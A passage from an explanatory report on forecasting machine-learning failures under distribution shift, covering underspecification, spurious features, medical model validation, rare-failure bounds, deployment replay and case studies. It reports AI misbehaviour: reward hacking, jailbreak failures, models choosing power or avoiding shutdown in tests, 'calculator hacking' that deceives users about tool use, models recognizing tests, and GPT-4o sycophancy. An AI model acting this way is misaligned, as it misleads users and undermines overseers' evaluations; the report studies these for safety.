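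Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models such as CLIP on the selected images without further training. Accuracy on the old and new data rose together, with a correlation of 0.94 for the X-rays. They argue that this does not show that broader training data removes the problem, because the models had not trained on the old data specifically. Both sets of images were either new to the models or already somewhere in their training data, so the test does not compare familiar data with unfamiliar data.

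Another reply, which Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to Florian Wenzel and colleagues, is that a feature isn't spurious if it helps on average in new settings. Salaudeen's group answers that the feature can still harm the patients for whom it is misleading. Both points can be true, since a forecaster may correctly predict a model's average accuracy at a hospital even though some patients there get worse results from it than from a model with a lower average.

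The benchmarks themselves may also be a poor sample of possible shifts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. If the new pictures also show cows on grass, a model that has only learned to recognize grass will pass the test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks have this flaw. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on old and new data should then have no strong positive linear relationship. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the misleading correlation must reverse or become much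 weaker in the new data.

This would explain why ordinary training did as well as the best methods designed for distribution shift when *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared them on seven datasets. If the tests contain no harmful change in spurious features, a method that removes those features offers no advantage.

A benchmark that is unsuitable for detecting spurious features can still be a fair sample of everyday shifts. If most real shifts are mild, like ImageNetV2, a forecast based on the line will usually be right. The argument therefore depends on how often real shifts reverse a cue that models rely on, and benchmarks chosen for convenience can't establish how often that happens.

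### Lines for language models

For language models, researchers usually compare losses. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They found that the loss $L_y$ on one dataset follows from the loss $L_x$ on another through a formula proposed earlier by David Brandfonbrener and colleagues:

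$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus could reach on the two datasets, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. This equation is called a loss-to-loss scaling law. Combined with a scaling law from compute to loss, it lets a developer estimate how well a larger model will predict the correct answers on a test.

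The researchers then changed one part of the training recipe at a time to see what moved the curve. Changing the training data moved it a great deal. Model size, the length of text a model processes at once and the settings of the training algorithm made almost no difference, and the tokenizer had little effect. Replacing Llama, a standard transformer, with Mamba, which has a quite different design, also hardly mattered. The models below have about 420 million parameters and trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. The first loss is an average over five collections of general text, and the second is an average over the correct answers to five tests.

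| Training data | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The two Llama models with a loss of 3.58 on general text differ by 0.74 on the tests. Most of that difference comes from MMLU, the exam covering 57 subjects, for which educational pages are presumably good preparation. The C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test. The pattern resembles the findings for CLIP, in that the training data determine which line a model is on and most other choices only move it along that line.

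A loss-to-loss law predicts how much probability a model gives the correct answer, not how often the model chooses it. One Mamba model never did better than chance on a set of hard science questions, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the law's curve throughout.

Two papers from 2026 support using loss to predict average results on other data. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* tested whether the geometry of a network's internal numbers could predict its loss on unfamiliar code. One geometric measure correlated strongly with that loss (0.83), but adding it to a prediction based on ordinary loss did not improve the prediction. *Uncheatable Eval* ranked 80 pretrained models by how well they compress scientific papers and code, which is another way of measuring loss. The order was nearly the same as when the models were ranked by accuracy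 on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (95% interval, 0.78 to 0.94). A correlation of this size is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but estimates for any single model can still have sizable errors.

A model's accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar data is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, once you control for its accuracy on data like its training data. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for related tasks. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 96% on data like its training data and 86% on one of the new datasets. On another, made of sentence pairs that share most of their words, it scored 50%, the same as guessing.

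For each saved copy of a model, the researchers calculated how far its score on each new dataset was above or below what its ordinary accuracy predicted. They then checked whether copies that beat the prediction on one dataset also beat it on others. For some pairs of datasets they did, and for others they fell below it. The same pair could show opposite patterns in two models, and larger models were no more consistent.

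The study covers one type of task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, each trained on no more than 128 examples of the task. Within those limits, it suggests that effective robustness depends on the particular combination of model and shift. A developer who finds that a model performs unusually well on one kind of new data therefore learns little about how it will perform on another.

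## Models that score alike in testing and fail differently

Developers can train a model twice on the same data and get two models with the same test score that behave very differently on new data, even if they change only the random seed. The seed can determine how a network fails and whether a small network acquires an ability at all.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), first circulated in 2020. They call the whole procedure for training and checking a model a pipeline. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many distinct models that do equally well on the test set. This matters because those models often behave differently after a distribution shift.

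Suppose, with invented numbers, that lung X-rays show both a real sign of disease and a technician's metal marker, and that either one alone gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time at the training hospital. A model that relies on the sign and a model that relies on the marker both score 90% there. At a hospital where technicians place the marker at random, the first still scores 90% and the second scores 50%. Nothing in the training data or the test favors one model over the other, so the random seed may determine which one training produces. If half of the training runs produce each kind of model, the average score at the new hospital is 70%, and a forecast of 70% is wrong by 20 points for every model.

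This differs from overfitting, the memorization of training examples. An ordinary test set reveals overfitting, whereas both models in the example pass that test.

It also differs from a shift that makes every model with a good test score fail. If the marker gave the right diagnosis 95% of the time at the training hospital, the best-scoring models would all use it and would all fail at the new one. The pneumonia classifiers that Zech and colleagues trained on hospitals with unequal rates of disease were probably of this kind, since recognizing the hospital improved their internal scores. Such failures are easier to foresee, because after seeing one model fail, we can expect the next to fail too.

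Developers usually look for underspecification by retraining a model with several random seeds. But agreement among the retrained models doesn't rule it out, because the training method may lead every run to the same solution when several are possible, and that solution may be wrong.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The clearest demonstration comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, using a large collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of a small final layer.

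On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples, and the copies were either all correct or all incorrect on 72%.

The researchers then used HANS, a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One tempting shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. It works for most such pairs in MNLI, and where it also works in HANS, the copies did very well. The table shows five types of sentence for which it gives the wrong answer. (The examples here are new ones of the same types.)

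| Type | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The chef was called by the pilot. | The chef called the pilot. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subject and object swapped | The chef called the pilot. | The pilot called the chef. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Relative clause | The chef called the pilot who the nurse knew. | The pilot called the nurse. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
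| Prepositional phrase | The chef beside the pilot called the nurse. | The nurse called the pilot. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Conjunction | The chef called the pilot and the nurse. | The pilot called the nurse. | 12% | 45% | 72% |

Some of these failures were much more predictable than others. Nearly all the copies failed completely on passives, so a researcher who had tested a few could have forecast the next one's score to within about four points. On swapped subjects and objects, the standard deviation between copies was 17 points, so even someone who knew the average would usually have been far off. The standard MNLI score would not have helped, because it hardly varied between copies.

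Small tests can exaggerate differences between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that the scores of 1,000 copies of a BERT model trained to recognize paraphrases had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The researchers estimated that it would have been only 0.21 on an unlimited test. The rest of the variation came from the particular examples in the test set. A small test can't explain the HANS results, because each type of sentence has 1,000 examples, which puts the sampling error at a little over one point for a score of 19%.

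The copies that handled word order and those that ignored it also seem to be different kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the two groups lie in separate regions of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the training loss for every setting of the parameters. Both regions contain solutions with low loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor moving a network from one to the other.

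A network can also switch between solutions during training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. From "The dog that can swim will bark", a model that follows sentence structure produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were steady and nearly the same for every seed. On unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching between the two, so their results depended on when training stopped.

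### Images, health records and newer language models

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in several fields. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, which averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. On brightened photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Even on pixelated photographs, the copies differed from one another by much less than the 56 points they lost on average, so a developer who had tested one copy on them could have predicted the others' accuracy fairly well.

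"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" compares retrained copies of the same models. Classifiers that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina had similar overall scores, but differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Skin classifiers with similar overall scores also differed more when tested separately on different skin types. Models that predict acute kidney injury from health records reacted differently to changes in the time of day in the records and the laboratory tests available. Copies of BERT varied in how strongly they associated occupations with gender.

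These experiments used models that are now several generations old. The BERT result still holds. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, retrained BERT, and it scored 84.6% ± 0.2 on MNLI and 9.5% ± 9.8 on a diagnostic subset. The evidence for newer and larger models is mixed.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on a 35-billion-parameter model trained to reason in a language with little available text. The researchers repeated the training with three seeds. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error, which is about ±3.4 points with 1,000 questions. This variation was also larger than the effect of any change to the training method that they had tested, although some of the model's behaviors stayed the same in every run.

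*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found much less variation. Its researchers trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-14B on worked mathematics solutions with three seeds, then tested it outside mathematics. By the end of training, the standard deviations on these tests were between 0.3 and 2.5 points. Some abilities declined in every run. The average score fell from 64.2% to 58.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 94.4% to 81.4% on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. A developer who had seen these declines in one run could have predicted them for the next.

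Studies that repeat all of pretraining are rarer because each run is expensive. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found language models largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities from different runs. Runs of the larger models grew more alike again late in training, but runs of the smallest never did. Runs also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as we would expect if seeds matter most where models have little data to learn from.

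Similar predictions of ordinary text don't guarantee similar failures, so this doesn't establish that scale reduces the problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 language models with a billion parameters each. It found that the choice of training data had the largest effect on how often a model's safety training failed, while the particular pretraining run had far more effect on which requests it failed on.

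Shifted data do not always magnify the effect of the seed much, either. On the WILDS benchmarks, which include the satellite and wildlife images discussed earlier, the standard deviation of scores between runs averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data. These figures exclude two datasets that measure accuracy on small groups, for which scores naturally vary more. *WILDS* (2020) suggests that this may be because each dataset includes several training settings, such as several hospitals, and a separate shifted validation set for choosing among models. Both give the developer information that a single training distribution lacks.

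### Why training picks up spurious features

Models rely on spurious features even when a perfectly reliable feature is available, not just when two cues are equally useful. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) identified two mechanisms behind this, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew. They proved their results for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and then tested the ideas on neural networks.

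Take the earlier example of cows, usually photographed on grass, and camels, usually photographed on sand. Let $x$ describe the animal's shape, with positive values for cows and negative values for camels, and let $s$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. The classifier computes

$$wx + vs$$

and answers "cow" if the result is positive. Shape alone is enough to classify every animal correctly, so $v$ could be zero.

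Geometric skew arises because a large group of photographs includes more hard cases than a small one. Suppose the many cows on grass include one in an odd pose with $x = 0.2$, while the few cows on sand all have $x$ of at least 1. The camels mirror the cows. With enough training, a linear classifier approaches the max-margin solution, which gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side while keeping $w^2 + v^2$ as small as possible. The two conditions that matter are

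$$0.2w + v \ge 1 \quad \text{(odd cow on grass)}, \qquad w - v \ge 1 \quad \text{(ordinary cow on sand)}$$

| Classifier | Weight on shape, $w$ | Weight on background, $v$ | $w^2 + v^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Max-margin | 1.67 | 0.67 | 3.2 |

The max-margin classifier uses the background to help classify oddly posed cows, because relying on shape alone would require a much larger weight. It classifies every training photograph correctly. But an oddly posed cow on sand gets a score of $1.67 \times 0.2 - 0.67 \approx -0.33$, so the classifier labels it a camel.

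Statistical skew can occur even without hard cases. Suppose the shape feature $x$ is $1$ for every cow and $-1$ for every camel, and 90% of the animals stand on their usual background. Both weights start at zero, so every example has the same loss, and the first training step moves each weight in proportion to its feature's average agreement with the label. This average is 1 for shape and $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ for background, so after one step the background has 80% as much weight as the shape.

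Later steps correct this, but very slowly. Once the classifier gets every example right, the loss is small and so are the adjustments. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's share of the score, relative to the shape's, shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Reducing it to half its value at 1,000 steps would take about a million steps in total.

To isolate this mechanism in neural networks, they built a dataset in which a spurious feature agreed with the label in half the images and disagreed in the other half. They then copied the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new hard cases, yet networks trained on the larger dataset relied more on the spurious feature.

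Both mechanisms make failures partly predictable. A developer who knows that 90% of the cows stand on grass can expect a classifier to do worse on cows in other places, and the problem to grow as that percentage rises. But the developer first has to know which feature to look at. In another experiment, the researchers gave most photographs of cats and dogs a bluish tint and a minority a greenish one, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the animal and a difference between two color channels, which nobody looking at the photographs would have noticed.

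### Medical models at new hospitals

In medicine, an external validation is a test of a model on patients from a hospital that had no part in developing it, such as the pneumonia classifier's test in Indiana. The classifier's internal results already gave good reason to expect it to perform worse there, but they did not show which patients it would misclassify.

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, provides a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center and measured an AUC of 0.63.

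At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients, so an alert added little information. Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from differences in how the two groups defined sepsis and its onset, which would be a concept shift. Outsiders can't retrain a proprietary model, so they can't tell whether a retrained version would have done better.

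A hospital that knew its patients and definitions differed from Epic's could reasonably have expected a lower AUC, but it would have had no good way to predict a fall of 0.13 to 0.20. A forecast of AUC also would not have identified the patients whose sepsis the model would miss. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues examined the same model at nine hospitals in one American network and found that its performance varied among them. Validating the model at one hospital therefore gives an uncertain forecast of its performance at another, even within the same network.

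The more recent X-ray study by Salaudeen and colleagues suggests the same thing. The average score was quite predictable, but the errors it hid could be found only with labels for the new images.

Failures are harder still to predict for individual patients, because equally accurate models can give the same patient different diagnoses even without a shift. Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), such models gave conflicting predictions on up to about half of the cases. One differing model was enough to make a case count as a conflict, so any two models may have disagreed less often. Even so, retraining could change the answer for many patients without changing the average score.

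### Stress tests

A developer can't know before training which solution a run will find, but can test the finished model. Tests that change the data in a chosen way, like HANS and the pixelated photographs, are called stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues recommend them because the models that an underspecified pipeline returns score alike on ordinary test sets. A developer could train several copies and keep the one that does best on the stress test.

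This works better when success on one test carries over to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines networks whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input, and tests whether the best seeds on one test set are also the best on a second. For handwritten digits, the correlation between the two sets was at least 0.966. For images of frost on Mars, it fell as low as 0.311, so a seed might have looked robust on the first test by chance.

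Disagreement between copies can also serve as a warning on unlabeled data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The 25 reward models trained for each task were about equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. When picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. Combining the scores of several reward models made it harder for the language model to exploit one model's mistakes, but did not prevent reward hacking, in which answers score highly without doing what the developers wanted. Disagreement also can't reveal mistakes that all the copies share, such as those on passive sentences, where a hundred copies of BERT would have agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

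The main limit of stress tests is that someone has to think of the right one. McCoy, Min and Linzen could measure the word-overlap shortcut because linguists had already suspected it and written sentences to expose it. Ravuru and Srivastava try to automate this step. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads unlabeled training examples and proposes possible shortcuts, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has a certain feature.
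2. Statistical tests keep the features that predict a label in two separate parts of the training data. In MNLI, for example, the word "never" goes with contradictions.
3. Another language model edits sentences to remove a feature without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's prediction shifts, it was using that feature.

The system rediscovered the word-overlap shortcut without being given it in advance. It confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate features, while a related model, RoBERTa, relied on only six. Retraining the last layer on data balanced for these features raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points.

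This removes much of the human guesswork, but only for features that a language model can propose and a program can detect in the training text. Mount Sinai's reversed X-ray images would have been a harder case, because the clue was in how one scanner stored its files. A person or program would have had to suspect the scanner before designing a stress test for it.

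## Rare and unforeseen failures of systems in use

A developer can run a finished model on many ordinary inputs and count the failures, without having to anticipate each one and design a stress test for it. But a failure too rare to turn up in testing can still happen often once millions of people use the system.

### What clean tests establish

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of running $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

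$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer who sees no failures in $n$ tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
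| 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the tests can't show that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day.

The bound also holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the later uses and the tester recognizes failures.

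### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each test by measuring how likely a query is to produce a bad output, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A model's output varies between attempts, so a request it nearly always refuses may still succeed once in a thousand tries. A developer can estimate this probability by sampling many outputs, or calculate the chance of one particular output from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. The developer can then learn how close the model is to producing a bad output, even from a query that has never produced one.

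Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The researchers convert each query's elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ is often close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, with $a$ negative. Setting that share to $1/n$ and solving gives

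$$-\log Q(n) = K\,n^{-c}, \qquad c = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad K = e^{b/a}$$

This is a power law, like a scaling law for loss, with the number of queries in place of training compute. The forecaster fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. In this invented example, the first two values are measured and the other two are forecasts:

| Queries, $n$ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
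|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q(n)$ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in queries reduces $-\log Q$ by a third, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the bad output about once in 60 tries, even though that output probably never appeared in the test.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write large numbers of queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others was to produce a specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had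 an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. They also studied misaligned actions with multiple-choice questions that offered a model the chance to gain power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had yet made the bad choice more likely than the good one.

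These forecasts extend across at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand tests to a billion uses would require six. The method also requires the developer to name the behavior beforehand. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They predict failures at a larger scale, as a scaling law predicts loss, and leave the effect of distribution shift to later work.

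The assumption is least likely to hold when someone is trying to make the model fail. An opponent chooses the distribution shift and can keep changing the queries until one causes a failure. A low failure rate on typical queries therefore gives little assurance, because the opponent has no reason to send typical ones.

### Replaying real conversations

For ordinary use, a developer can get test inputs from nearly the right distribution by reusing real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

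1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who permit it, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another model search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and add any important ones to the list of known kinds.
4. Fix the grading instructions and measure how often each kind occurs. This rate is the forecast.
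5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The researchers predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. They finalized these predictions before looking at the results, but OpenAI had already released the model, and the researchers had changed their method since the release. Retrospective tests on two earlier releases brought the total to 60 predicted rates, most of them within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

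Some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, which makes a correlation that high easier to achieve. A harder test is to compare the method with a forecast of no change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replaying conversations would do better overall, but the results did not support it.

| How much the real rate changed | Kinds of misbehavior | Replay closer than "no change" |
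|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 11 | 8 |
| By less | 9 | 3 |

Replay was thus more useful where the rate really changed. Across the releases, it predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, got the direction right 54% of the time on the kinds of failure they cover, while replay got it right 92% of the time on those same kinds. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so they can't choose the better method for each one.

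The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They then had GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations in the simulator and found that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulator and ChatGPT. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked therefore caused less error than the simulator's differences from ChatGPT, which OpenAI can partly fix.

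This is some of the best evidence that everyday shifts between releases can be mild. But it covers successive models in one product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it holds when a model gains substantially new abilities or tools. In a further experiment with a larger shift, they replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better only 64% of the time.

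Replay also reduces a distribution shift that testing itself creates. A model that can recognize a test may behave differently during it, in which case the results don't represent its behavior in real use. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labeled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

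Agent sessions are harder to replay because the agent's actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. An unreleased model also can't safely repeat those actions on live systems. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge picked the imitation over the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after OpenAI gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access.

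Step 3 is the part that could reveal a failure nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found afterward that their search would have caught it before release. This is only one success, and the failure was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of being missed when a million are replayed, but would occur about 100 times in a billion.

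### Predicting individual errors

A user needs more than a failure rate to decide which answers to distrust. The most obvious guide is the model's own confidence. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, but a model calibrated on old data can be badly miscalibrated on new data. In the earlier example, patients with the lung shadow had an 84% chance of pneumonia at one hospital and a 9% chance at another.

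Some researchers instead train a separate model, called an assessor, on records of which questions a language model answered correctly. *PredictaBoard* (2025) supplies these records for a range of language models and scores each model together with its assessor. Before the language model receives a question, the assessor predicts whether it will answer correctly, so a user can send the question elsewhere if a wrong answer is likely.

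Scoring a model together with its assessor can change which model looks best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and no assessor can foresee its errors. Another answers only 80 correctly, but its assessor flags 18 of its 20 errors along with 7 correct answers. A user who skips the flagged questions gets 73 right answers out of 75 from the second model, or 97%, compared with 90% from the first model on all 100 questions.

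An assessor is also a trained model, so it can fail under distribution shift. For example, an assessor that has learned which words appear in hard mathematics questions may be useless for legal questions. PredictaBoard therefore tests assessors on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues try to solve this by describing every question in the same general terms. Their method, set out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), uses 18 written rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale, according to *Scales++* (2025), which builds on the method. A model's results on the rated questions give its ability on each scale, and the assessor predicts whether the model will succeed on a question by comparing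 these abilities with the question's demands.

Item response theory, the basis of Epoch AI's index, estimates a question's difficulty from how other models did on it. The rubrics provide ratings for a question before any model has tried it, so an assessor can make predictions about an entirely new benchmark. Zhou and colleagues report high predictive power on new tasks, new benchmarks, and new questions of familiar kinds. A profile of many abilities also contains information that a single number leaves out, such as why GPT-5 reliably completes some two-hour tasks and always fails others.

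The method predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, but it is less suited to failures that have little to do with difficulty. For example, a spurious feature can cause an error on an easy question, and a model that flatters its users doesn't do so because the task is too hard.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

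OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what the company knew before it released an update to GPT-4o. The standard test results generally looked good, and a small share of real users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but their comments concerned tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and were researching related problems, yet none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favorable results and released the update.

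This failure was neither rare nor the result of an obvious distribution shift. The trial involved people using the actual product, so it probably contained many sycophantic replies. But OpenAI measured success partly by users' approval, and people often approve of flattery, so OpenAI counted some of the failures as successes. A larger trial would have reduced random error but not this bias.

The training may have had the same flaw. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so a developer who assumed that the effects would add up would have predicted a better model.

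Sycophancy was therefore a known kind of failure, but its rate had not been measured. A test for it would probably have given a useful warning, and OpenAI has since added one to its release process. OpenAI has also begun to look for problems it has not specified in advance, by having models search past conversations for points where a user's mood worsens and then examine whether ChatGPT's behavior could have been the cause. This method would not detect flattery well, however, because flattery tends to improve the user's mood.

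### Driverless cars on freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has far better data on its average failure rate than most language model developers have on theirs. Fortune (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

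The two findings are compatible. An average over 270 million miles mostly reflects common situations, and a freeway closure with police holding back traffic is uncommon. By the $3/n$ rule, even a kind of event that never happened in those miles could happen as often as once every 90 million miles. The rule assumes independent failures, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so one unusual scene can produce several failures within a short time.

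Road construction is a foreseeable hazard that anyone planning tests for a driverless car would include. Predicting what the car will do at a particular closure is much harder, because cones, signs, police cars and traffic can be arranged in countless ways. The crash statistics were a sound basis for predicting injuries across the whole fleet, but they did not establish that the cars would obey road closures, because a car can disobey one without crashing.

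### The AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an unforeseen failure during testing in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, across seven models, in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

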